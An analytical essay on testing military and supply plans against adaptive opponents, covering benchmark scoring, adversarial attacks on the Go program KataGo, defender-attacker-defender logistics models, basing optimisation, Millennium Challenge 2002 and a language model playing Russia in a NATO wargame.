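The fall in advantage follows from the formula. The highest of 16 random scores is usually higher than a single random score, so Red's average quality rises with its budget. Blue's quality stays the same, so Blue's advantage must fall by a quarter of Red's gain. Red's quality rose by .150 from the smallest budget to the largest, which implies a fall of .0375. The reported fall is .038. The other rows fit equally well if Blue's average quality is about .233 throughout.

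Under the formula, the highest-quality Red plan always does the most damage, so Red can find it without looking at Blue's plan. If Blue had a much better plan, its advantage would start higher but fall by the same .038 against the same Red plans. A larger budget therefore can't expose a weakness specific to one Blue plan or change which of two Blue plans ranks first.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every player has a single rating and the result is the difference between two ratings. They point out that the choice of opponent in such a game doesn't affect which player is best. AdvPlan-Bench's advantage has this form, apart from the constants. Most real games also have a cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a choice that beats one opponent loses to another.

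The depot has a cyclic part too. The table shows the tonnes delivered by two plans that each use a single road.

| Blue's plan | Red closes the north road | Red closes the south road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 tonnes north | 0 | 100 |
| All 100 tonnes south | 100 | 0 |

The northern plan is 100 tonnes worse than the southern one in the left column and 100 tonnes better in the right column. No pair of separate quality scores could reproduce this reversal. Under AdvPlan-Bench's formula, the gap between two Blue plans would be the same in both columns, because Red's quality cancels out. For example, a Blue plan with a quality of 0.4 would lead one with a quality of 0.2 by 0.05 against every Red plan. Testers can apply the same check to any benchmark. If the gap between two Blue plans never changes with Red's reply, the benchmark is grading the plans separately.

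### Which Red is strongest

Kapanova and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing Red's plan. One uses a constraint score, an automatic grade for features such as clear objectives, supply and risk mitigation.

| How Red chooses | Blue's advantage | Blue's win rate | Red's constraint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random plan | .518 | .900 | .730 |
| Highest quality of eight | .486 | .820 | .731 |
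| Best mix of quality and constraint score, from eight | .489 | .807 | .758 |
| Fixed program standing in for a language model | .496 | .700 | 1.000 |

The Red that picks the highest-quality option of eight has the largest advantage. The fixed program has the highest win rate but ranks only third on advantage. The simulator bases each side's power partly on its constraint score, and the fixed program gets the full constraint score, which probably explains the difference. Kapanova and colleagues included this program to test the connection for a language model, so its result is not evidence of how well a real language model would play Red.

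The two measures also conflict across the templates. With a budget of eight, Blue's advantage was lowest in humanitarian evacuation, at .475, but Blue won all 30 of those scenarios. Its advantage was highest in the multi-domain template, at .496, where it won only 14 of 30. The simulator also counts the raw capability of each side's forces, which may decide many of these battles regardless of the plans.

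An attempt to strengthen Blue's plans had mixed results. Five programs each proposed a variant of the plan, Red replied to each variant, and the best two received additions meant to counter Red's strongest reply. The selected plans had an average advantage of .509, but they won 122 scenarios, one fewer than the original plans won against the best of eight. The benchmark's measure of pressure from Red fell by .003, too little to distinguish from no change.

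Each scenario had a framing, such as one favourable to Blue, but the software at first stored it only as a label and didn't use it to write the plans. Changing the framing therefore changed the result by exactly zero. After the researchers fixed the fault, the change was .066. They present this as a lesson about building benchmarks and don't claim to have measured the effect of framing on real plans. Changing an input that ought to matter is an easy way to test any simulator, because a working model will rarely return exactly the same result.

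Kapanova and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. Their scenarios and scores are synthetic, no language model took part, and no military experts checked the ratings. They say the benchmark provides no evidence about real-world decision quality and that nobody should use it for real planning. Publishing a result for each response budget is still good practice, but the score would have to depend on how Red's reply affects Blue's particular plan.

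### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

The board game Go shows what a more thorough search can find. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues tested it, learned by playing against copies of itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

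Self-play should remove weaknesses, because a copy that exploits one wins games, and training on those games should correct it. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a separate opponent, called an adversarial policy, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could submit any position and use the output to predict KataGo's moves. An untrained opponent would have lost almost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against earlier, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

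Their first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by steering the game into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. When the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, the same opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a new opponent against the repaired KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured them. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Its training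 took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

The adversarial policy beats KataGo, which beats strong professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned its method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, though players had used KataGo since 2019.

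### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attack had almost stopped working, and it won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

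Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

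| Defence | Result against earlier attackers | Win rate of a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | never lost to the original | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | won nearly all games, given some search | 42% |
| Vision transformer | lost 2.5% of games to the original, at 512 visits | 78% |

All three newly trained attackers used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which needlessly gave away two stones. The attack that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

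The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. More search by KataGo also helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Defending against known attacks takes little computing, and in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

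The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions. KataGo's developer similarly wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare in self-play, which leaves the program too few examples to learn from, and that they come in an enormous number of variants. An attacker will probably stop after finding one or two flaws, because it has little reason to look for more once it is winning. A tester who repairs the flaw an opponent found should therefore expect others to remain.

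In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers cut what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. But those games came from a known attacker, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also done well against known attackers before failing against new ones.

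### What this means for self-play in military planning

In May 2026, the Pentagon invited proposals for software that would use self-play to generate courses of action. The software would develop Blue's and Red's strategies together in high-fidelity simulators, without assuming the enemy's tactics in advance. The most important criterion is the ability to defeat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy, according to the text reproduced by the procurement site G2Xchange. Proposals were due on 24 June, according to Sweetspot (2026), another procurement site.

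KataGo would have met such a criterion. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but KataGo still had a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit. The Pentagon also asks for approximate Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side can gain much by changing its own. A strategy close to equilibrium would have low exploitability, but beating red teams can't show this unless the teams have searched hard for weaknesses.

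A better test would give a separate team a frozen copy of the software and a stated amount of computing power with which to train an opponent against it. The team would have to train a new opponent after every repair, because the old one learned to exploit only the old weakness. IFPV's predicting enemy would not meet this standard, because it was trained on recorded battles and not to beat a particular planner.

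### Where the comparison breaks down

KataGo chooses a move in every position, while a course of action may be fixed for the whole run. A fixed plan is easier to attack because Blue doesn't react, so Red needs only one good reply. The Go results apply more directly to the software that writes the plans than to any single plan. If every plan it writes puts the reserves in the same place, an opponent could learn that pattern and exploit it.

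A trained opponent is probably a harsher test than most real enemies. The ring attacker had unlimited access to a copy of its target and trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one graphics processor, whereas an enemy headquarters normally gets one attempt and has no copy of Blue's software. Keeping that software secret offers only partial protection, though, because an attack developed against one program can work against another. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand with the same idea.

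Go also has exact rules, so a win on a computer would also count in the real game. An opponent trained in a combat simulator might exploit a mistake in the simulator, such as a road with no capacity limit. Someone would then have to work out whether the flaw was in the plan or the simulator. The early-passing attack on Go programs was a mild case of this problem, because it depended on a scoring rule designed for computer play.

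Exploitability can also fail to show that a situation is hopeless. If Red can close both roads to the base, no plan delivers anything, so the value of the game is zero and every plan has an exploitability of zero. A staff would need to know that all its plans fail, and how likely the enemy is to have the forces to close both roads.

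## Supply and basing plans under attack

Rule checks work best in logistics, where staffs usually have figures for capacity, travel time and stock, and a program can compare a plan with them in seconds. The same figures let software find the cheapest plan, which tends to put most of the load on the best link. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, warn that an efficient supply chain comes to resemble a spanning tree, a network with just enough links to connect every point. Such a plan would pass every check on capacity and timing, but an enemy could cut off part of the network by breaking any one link.

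A program can often calculate exactly which attack on a network of supply routes would be worst, whereas AdvPlan-Bench's Red samples a limited number of replies and may miss the worst one.

### Prepare, attack, reroute

Brown and his colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School call their method a defender-attacker-defender model. It comes from operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well, and has three moves. Blue prepares within a budget, for example by protecting some links. Red sees the preparations and makes the most damaging attack it can afford. Blue then reroutes as cheaply as possible. In symbols:

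lowest worst-case cost = min over w in W [ max over x in X(w) [ min over y in Y(x) of c·y ] ]

Here w is Blue's preparation and W is the set of preparations it can afford. Red chooses its attack x from X(w), the attacks still possible after that preparation. The supply flows y are limited to Y(x), the flows still possible after the attack. The costs c include a penalty for every tonne that fails to arrive.

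For example, suppose a base needs 100 tonnes, each missing tonne costs 20, and three routes lead there.

| Route | Capacity | Cost per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railway | 60 t | 1 |
| Highway | 50 t | 2 |
| Hill track | 20 t | 5 |

Without an attack, Blue sends 60 tonnes by rail, 40 by highway and none by the hill track, at a cost of 60 + 80 = 140. Red can close one route. To prepare, Blue can either protect one route so that Red cannot close it or widen the hill track to carry 50 tonnes, but not both.

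The calculation starts with the last move, Blue's rerouting. If Blue has prepared nothing and Red closes the railway, Blue sends 50 tonnes by highway at a cost of 100 and 20 tonnes by the track at a cost of another 100. The other 30 tonnes never arrive, which adds 600, for a total of 800. The table gives the cheapest rerouting in every case.

| Preparation | Red closes railway | Red closes highway | Red closes track | Worst case |
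| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 800 | 560 | 140 | 800 |
| Protect railway | 140 | 560 | 140 | 560 |
| Protect highway | 800 | 140 | 140 | 800 |
| Protect track | 800 | 560 | 140 | 800 |
| Widen track | 350 | 260 | 140 | 350 |

Red picks the highest cost in each row, and Blue picks the row where that cost is lowest. Blue should therefore widen the track, even though it is the most expensive route and carries nothing in peacetime, because the wider track helps whether Red closes the railway or the highway. If Blue protected the railway instead, which seems more natural, Red would close the highway.

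If Red can close two routes, Blue's worst case is 1,250 with the wider track and 860 with the protected railway, so protecting the railway becomes the better choice. Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for several sizes of attack when Blue doesn't know what Red can do.

### What an exact answer proves

A larger network has too many combinations to list, so a solver works in rounds. In the example, it could start with no preparation and find Red's worst attack, which is closing the railway. It then finds the best preparation against that attack alone, which is protecting the railway, at a cost of 140. Red's best reply is to close the highway, which raises the cost to 560, so the solver adds that attack to its list. Widening the track is the best preparation against the two listed attacks, with a worst-case cost of 350. No attack on the wider track costs more than 350, so the solver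 can stop.

No preparation can keep the cost below 350 against both attacks on the list, and no permitted attack can push the cost of the wider track above 350. Together, these limits prove that no preparation has a lower worst-case cost than widening the track, so the solver did not have to check closing the track.

Simulated runs with sampled attacks can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack tried. Brown and colleagues tested their method on a standard imaginary power grid with 69 lines, and Red could cut four of them. That allows about 865,000 combinations, or slightly fewer because some lines share towers. If only one combination is the worst, a tester drawing attacks at random would need about 2.6 million draws for a 95% chance of trying it.

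The grid also shows that protecting every line in the worst attack, a sensible rule of thumb, can be worse than protecting only some of them. Without any protection, the worst attack hit four lines and cost $915,023 an hour, mostly in unmet demand for power. Blue could protect eight lines. Protecting all four of those lines, and choosing the other four as well as possible, reduced the worst-case cost to $538,192 an hour. The best defence protected only two of the four and reduced it to $421,028.

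Brown and colleagues criticise priority lists for a similar reason. Adding one item to the best short list doesn't necessarily produce the best longer list. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two trucks it might choose two other places.

In 2006 they could solve the three-move model only for modest networks. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) describes a version for transport networks that also breaks the problem into smaller parts.

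### Assumptions about Red and Blue

The proof covers only the attacks that the model permits. If Red can close roads in the model but not burn fuel stocks, the proof does not show whether the plan would survive an attack on fuel stocks. The model also fixes Red's budget in advance. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) notes that any change in the attack budget, the protection budget or the load on the grid requires solving the model again.

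Red is also assumed to know everything about the network and Blue's preparations. This assumption is cautious, because a less informed enemy can do no more damage, but it ignores the value of secrecy. In a border-patrol model by Brown and colleagues, the chance of detecting an intruder was 0.11 with the strongest set of visible measures. It was 0.6 with one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks, although Brown and colleagues expected intruders to learn about these hidden measures eventually.

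In *Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024), Blue keeps its choice of routes secret from Red. On a map of southern Britain with two trains and two trucks, Blue's best strategy is to pick one of four plans at random, with calculated probabilities. One train follows nearly the same route in all four plans, so Red could always catch it. Yet one of Red's best attacks ignores that train, because its long route delivers less than the shorter ones.

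Most of these models also assume that an attack on an unprotected link always works and that protection never fails. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (Affar and Medal, 2024) replaces both assumptions with probabilities that depend on how much each side spends, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

The model overstates Blue's ability to recover in the last move, because it assumes that Blue learns of the attack and finds the cheapest rerouting immediately. In practice, trucks may already be on the closed road, or the dispatcher may not know that the bridge is down. IFPV errs in the other direction by making Blue follow its original plan whatever happens. A real operation probably falls between the two, so a cautious staff could calculate the worst case both with and without rerouting.

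### Where to station forces before a conflict

Basing plans raise the same problem on a larger scale. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, ask where to station aircraft, munitions, fuel depots, maintenance crews and medical units before anyone knows which threat will materialise. Their first experiment has 20 assets and five Indo-Pacific bases, with room for five assets at each. Readiness falls at every step, and a fixed rule decides when to maintain or resupply an asset. The score is:

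efficiency = readiness × coverage / log(cost + 2)

Coverage is the share of bases with at least one asset, and cost is spending on maintenance and supply.

The baseline is a greedy planner that fills the most valuable base first, then the next. Twenty assets exactly fill four bases, so the fifth stays empty. After ten steps, the greedy plan scores 0.222 and a random placement scores 0.278. Norris and colleagues call this a 25.1% penalty, although the greedy plan's score is 20% below the random one. The whole difference comes from coverage, which is 0.8 for the greedy plan and 1 for the random placement. A rule that every base must hold at least one asset would have caught the fault without a simulated adversary.

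They also report that greedy's readiness, after allowing for threats, is 57.3% lower when the enemy targets valuable bases than under a mild, even threat. Most of that fall occurs because the targeted threat is much more severe, not because the planning is greedy. With the paper's base values, an even spread across all five bases would still lose about 55%.

Their first improvement ranks bases by value multiplied by the chance of escaping the threat, averaged over a set of scenarios. When threats follow base value, this beats the greedy method by 19.8% with five scenarios, 15.3% with 20 and 9.9% with 100. Norris and colleagues conclude that 5 to 20 scenarios capture most of the benefit. But they apparently scored each plan on the same scenarios used to choose it, and a planner can fit five scenarios more closely than 100, so the 9.9% gain is probably the most realistic estimate.

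### An enemy with a fixed list of attacks

Norris and colleagues then let Red respond to where Blue puts its assets. Red has a list of threat scenarios, each with a prior probability, and changes the probabilities as follows:

new probability = (1 − λ) × prior probability + λ × exposure in this scenario / total exposure in all scenarios

Exposure is the sum across bases of the threat at each base times the number of assets there. For a rational enemy, λ is the chance that it observes Blue's placement. The robust planner places its assets, lets Red change the probabilities, and then repositions the assets. It repeats the last two steps until the placement stops changing or ten rounds have passed.

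The most favourable test for this method uses a deceptive prior, with a 95% chance of no threat and a 5% chance of an almost certainly destructive attack on the most valuable base. Each base can now hold all 20 assets, and the ordinary planner puts them all in the most valuable one. The formula then raises the probability of the attack as Red observes more.

| Chance that Red observes the placement | Probability of the attack | Ordinary planner's score | Robust planner's score |
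| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | .0623 | .0623 |
| 25% | 29% | .0523 | .0598 |
| 50% | 53% | .0424 | .0574 |
| 75% | 76% | .0324 | .0567 |
| 100% | 100% | .0224 | .0576 |

The attack probabilities apply to the ordinary plan. In the last row, the robust planner scores 158% more, the paper's main result, by moving the assets to the second-best base, where the listed attack poses no threat. A real enemy that could see the move might attack the second base instead, but Red's list includes no such attack. Even with full observation, Red spreads its probability across the listed attacks in proportion to exposure instead of picking the worst one, which makes it a weaker opponent than the attacker in Brown and colleagues' model.

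The robust method did badly in two other tests, both with full observation. It scored .0272 when the main threat was to the most valuable base and .0256 when the threats covered the top two, while the ordinary planner scored .0645 in both. These losses are 58% and 60%, though Norris and colleagues call them small in their discussion of limits. Each is larger in absolute terms than the gain under the deceptive prior. If all four tested priors were equally likely, the ordinary planner would do better on average against a fully observing Red.

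Norris and colleagues attribute the losses to their loop, which can cycle or overshoot instead of settling on a good answer. They suggest limiting the assumed chance of observation, or replacing the loop's inner step with one that minimises the worst outcome. The problem looks small enough for an exact solution. If the 20 assets were interchangeable, they could be divided among the five bases in only 10,626 ways, and a computer could score every one.

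### The price of robustness

In another experiment, with eight bases, Norris and colleagues measured how much value Blue has to give up to be safer. They planned against scenarios that increasingly targeted valuable bases, then tested each placement on 50 new, harsher scenarios.

| Strength of targeting in planning | Readiness in harsh scenarios | Base value given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .2612 | 0% |
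| 0.2 | .2596 | about 0% |
| 0.4 | .2708 | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | .3088 | 10.7% |

Over the whole range, readiness improves by 18% while the average value of the bases used falls by 10.7%. The paper claims that most of this improvement can be had with a fall in value of under 3%, but in its own figures a 2.1% fall gives only a fifth of the improvement.

The figures don't show the diminishing returns that Norris and colleagues describe, either. Each percentage point of value given up raises readiness by about .0047 in the first part of the range and .0044 in the second, a nearly constant rate. A planner who thinks the first step is worthwhile should probably take the second as well. The paper calls this readiness "worst-case", but it appears to be an average over the 50 harsh scenarios, so a single attack could do much more damage.

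Their last experiment compares the robust method with simpler ones in two regions, again using readiness in harsh scenarios.

| Method of ranking bases | Indo-Pacific | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value alone (greedy) | .272 | .290 |
| Value after average threat | .324 | .327 |
| Value after the worst threat to each base | .338 | .337 |
| Robust method with a reacting Red | .320 | .312 |

All three methods that account for threats beat the greedy method, but the robust method is the weakest of the three. Norris and colleagues defend it as more stable when intelligence estimates change. In a sensitivity analysis that randomly changed the scenario weights by up to 30%, the robust method kept every Indo-Pacific asset in place, while the average-threat method kept 90%. In Europe, the average-threat method was more stable, keeping 100% of assets in place compared with 95.3% for the robust method.

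They also expanded a danger zone around a fixed point. Once the zone reached the most valuable base, half of the greedy method's assets were inside it, while the robust and average-threat methods kept all their assets outside. Those two methods had the same readiness at every distance, so avoiding the zone required information about the threat but not a model of an enemy that reacts.

According to the abstract, paired significance tests validated all the findings, but the published tests cover only the first experiment. The deceptive-prior test appears to use a single random starting state. The model treats assets as independent, although aircraft are of little use without fuel or maintenance crews. Norris and colleagues list modelling these dependencies as future work.

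### Supply plans written by language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a language model's supply plan against an enemy that reacts to it. The most thorough recent test, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), is civilian. Four models managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion, failing suppliers and surges in demand. The simulation showed them only symptoms, such as longer waits at the port, and required them to place an order and explain it every week.

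A score of 0 meant matching a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the symptoms. A score of 1 meant matching a statistical planner that received the same symptoms as the models but was also given the true probabilities behind them. The four models detected 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two did worse than the simple rule. Their records suggest they often spent more on protection than it was worth.

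A rule check could have passed those orders, since an expensive order can still be valid. The simulation revealed the waste, but not whether an enemy could exploit a model's habits. Deb and Krishnan fix every disruption before the first week so that all planners face the same events. A port is therefore no more likely to close if a model always routes urgent orders through it.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations*, built an assistant for planning airlifts. A conventional solver writes the plan, and a checker tests it against the constraints. Their experiment measured whether the language model could tell if the user wanted to look something up, change a record or make a plan. This is worth testing because a misunderstood request can produce a valid plan for the wrong task, but the experiment did not measure the quality of the plans. The language-model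 agents in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) react to one another, but as competitors and trading partners rather than attackers.

Federal News Network (2026) reported in August that several large parts of the Pentagon would test prototypes of a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool until March. The tool is meant to use AI to predict supply problems. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* describes two generative tools, Thunderforge and Stormbreaker, as modelling supply under contested conditions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published results for any of these tools against a reacting enemy.

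### Does planning for the worst case waste resources?

The objection is that Blue pays for spare capacity every day to guard against an attack that may never come. STOCKTAKE's two weakest models show that spending too much on protection is a real failure. A worst-case calculation can encourage this overspending because it ignores how likely the attack is.

The best reply is to compare the cost and savings of each added unit of protection separately. In the railway example, each extra tonne of capacity on the hill track saves 15 if Red closes the railway, because a tonne that would have been missing, at a cost of 20, arrives at a cost of 5. This holds for the first 30 extra tonnes, after which nothing is missing and more capacity saves nothing. At a maintenance cost of 1.5 per tonne of capacity per delivery, the first 30 extra tonnes pay for themselves if Red closes the railway on at least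 one delivery in ten.

Brown and colleagues found that adding a few alternative routes to a supply chain, or moving its spare capacity, could make it much less vulnerable at little expense, while protecting existing infrastructure against attack was often costly.

Overestimating Red can also do less harm than underestimating it. If Blue protects the railway because it expects two closures and Red makes only one, Blue's worst case is 560, compared with 350 if it had widened the track. If Blue widens the track and Red closes two routes, the worst case is 1,250, compared with 860 if it had protected the railway. The first mistake raises the worst case by 210 and the second by 390. Černý and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where overestimating Red's budget hurt Blue relatively little and underestimating it hurt a lot. Other networks could reverse this, especially if protection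 is expensive, so a staff would need to calculate the effect of both mistakes for its own case.

A break-even chance of one in ten is also harder to apply to enemy attacks than to weather, because the chance of an attack depends partly on Blue's preparations. Closing the railway raises Blue's cost by 660 without the wider track and by 210 with it, so Red may prefer another target once the track is built. A staff that estimates the chance of attack from past closures could therefore undervalue the track before building it, and then think it unnecessary once the attacks stop.

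## Who plays the enemy: human officers and language models

The attacker in Brown and colleagues' supply model always makes the most damaging attack its resources allow. A real enemy may hold back, misread the situation or do something the model's list of possible attacks leaves out. Exercises therefore often have an experienced officer play the enemy, known as Red, and some now use a language model. Either kind of Red can be hard to beat without behaving like the real enemy, and the reverse is also possible.

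### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about this arose from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million experiment that ran for three weeks that July and August. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the experiment was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. More than 13,500 service members took part, some in live exercises and others in linked computer simulations. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes a Blue staff of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and a Red staff of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. The scenario was set in 2007, and Red represented a country like Iraq or Iran.

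Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion to follow, so he struck first with missiles launched from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's account, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. The exercise's controllers, who had the final say on results, counted only four ships as destroyed and put the rest back in the game.

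They then tightened the limits on Red, which Van Riper listed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), partly declassified by the Pentagon in 2024. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's chief of staff. At night, Blue's ground forces could start a fight but Red's could not. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue killed him on 9 August. Zenko adds that Red had to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could easily destroy them.

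Van Riper concluded that Blue had not faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after 29 July, and that nobody should treat the later results as a test of the concepts. General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance. But the command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory".

### The organisers' reasons

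Kernan and his director of experiments, Major General Dean Cash, defended the limits at a September 2002 press briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Live troops were waiting to take part, and their C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons because the exercise lacked the time and space for Blue to respond as it could in a real war, by waiting for the chemicals to disperse or by landing somewhere else.

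He also thought the loss of the fleet was partly an artefact of the exercise's setup. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to the same positions. The Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at commercial traffic.

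These are good reasons not to treat the strike as a forecast of a real fleet's losses. Van Riper's report answers part of the objection. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had estimated the damage, then learned that a software limit had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by those missiles, the number of ships lost fell by only one. But his revised estimate still did not place the ships back over the horizon, so the true losses could still have been much lower.

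The strike also exposed a weakness in Blue's intelligence work that had little to do with where the ships were. On 26 July, Red had rehearsed the attack with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. An intelligence summary from 15 July had described Red training for a near-simultaneous missile attack on a valuable American target. Cash said that he knew the attack was coming and watched Blue's staff miss it, although Blue's commander suspected something. Cash acknowledged that the intelligence method the staff was testing had failed.

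Putting the ships back was reasonable, because otherwise thousands of troops would have missed their training and the command would have learned little about the rest of the operation. But officials claimed too much for what followed. Zenko reports that they said the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. Kernan was more careful in September, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

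Kernan had also told Van Riper that he was playing out of character and that the real enemy would never have done this. Van Riper made a similar complaint about the controllers. His forces avoided radio and relied on couriers and light signals from airfield towers, but the controllers assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper called this a "mirror image" of Blue. Neither man could prove that his view of the enemy was realistic, because the enemy was imaginary.

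### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which a language model, "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of the five turns, the officers had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority, and the model produced a single Russian decision that could combine several actions.

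The institute's prompt assigned numerical weights to Russian institutions and gave the largest to Putin's regime. It also penalised escalation, using the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but did not rewrite any decisions.

The model's moves put pressure on the players. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The officers then disagreed about whether to keep pressing or hold back for fear of losing the public argument.

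The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged the model's play and recognised its mixture of legal claims, deniable actions and limited military pressure from Russia's real behaviour. Wolfe reports their opinions without scores, and no human team played Russia in a parallel game, so it is unclear whether an officer would have done better or worse than the model.

The experts also found a lot missing. The model never made a nuclear threat, approached another head of state directly or reacted out of proportion, although they considered such behaviour typical of Putin's leadership. The prompt had the model act for Putin but did not describe his tolerance for risk. It also omitted the GRU (Russia's military intelligence service) and strategic culture, such as the fear of humiliation and the expectation that Western governments will back down first. The model's Russia had none of the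 supply problems, corruption and distorted reporting that hamper the real country.

Wolfe says the model was probably cautious because it was penalised for escalation and because training on written material tends to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers. Nobody ran the game without the penalty, so the two effects cannot be separated. The officers also felt that Russia kept up much the same pressure whatever NATO did. The prompt let NATO's actions change the weights, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but this made little difference to the model's behaviour. An enemy like that is close to a scripted opponent, even though a language model writes its moves.

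The model also made simpler errors. It offered Poland favourable terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that does not provide for such zones. A check against a list of current trade links would have caught the gas error before the players saw it.

Expert opinion is a limited test of realism. Experts compare a simulated enemy with the real enemy's past behaviour, so they tend to approve of a model that repeats it. Kernan's verdict on Van Riper shows the risk that experts will consider surprising behaviour unrealistic until a real enemy does the same thing. Wolfe acknowledges that validating an artificial adversary's behaviour is inherently difficult.

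### Human and model players in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared human players with language models. The Arctic game lacked this comparison, but it used newer models. They gave the same fictional crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that each simulated whole teams. In the first move, the players advised the US president about Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group. In the second, they responded after an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose among 21 actions over the two moves.

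GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models therefore resembled the experts less. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 80 simulated games per set-up and 48 human teams, a gap of up to roughly 18 percentage points could go undetected for an action that half the teams chose.

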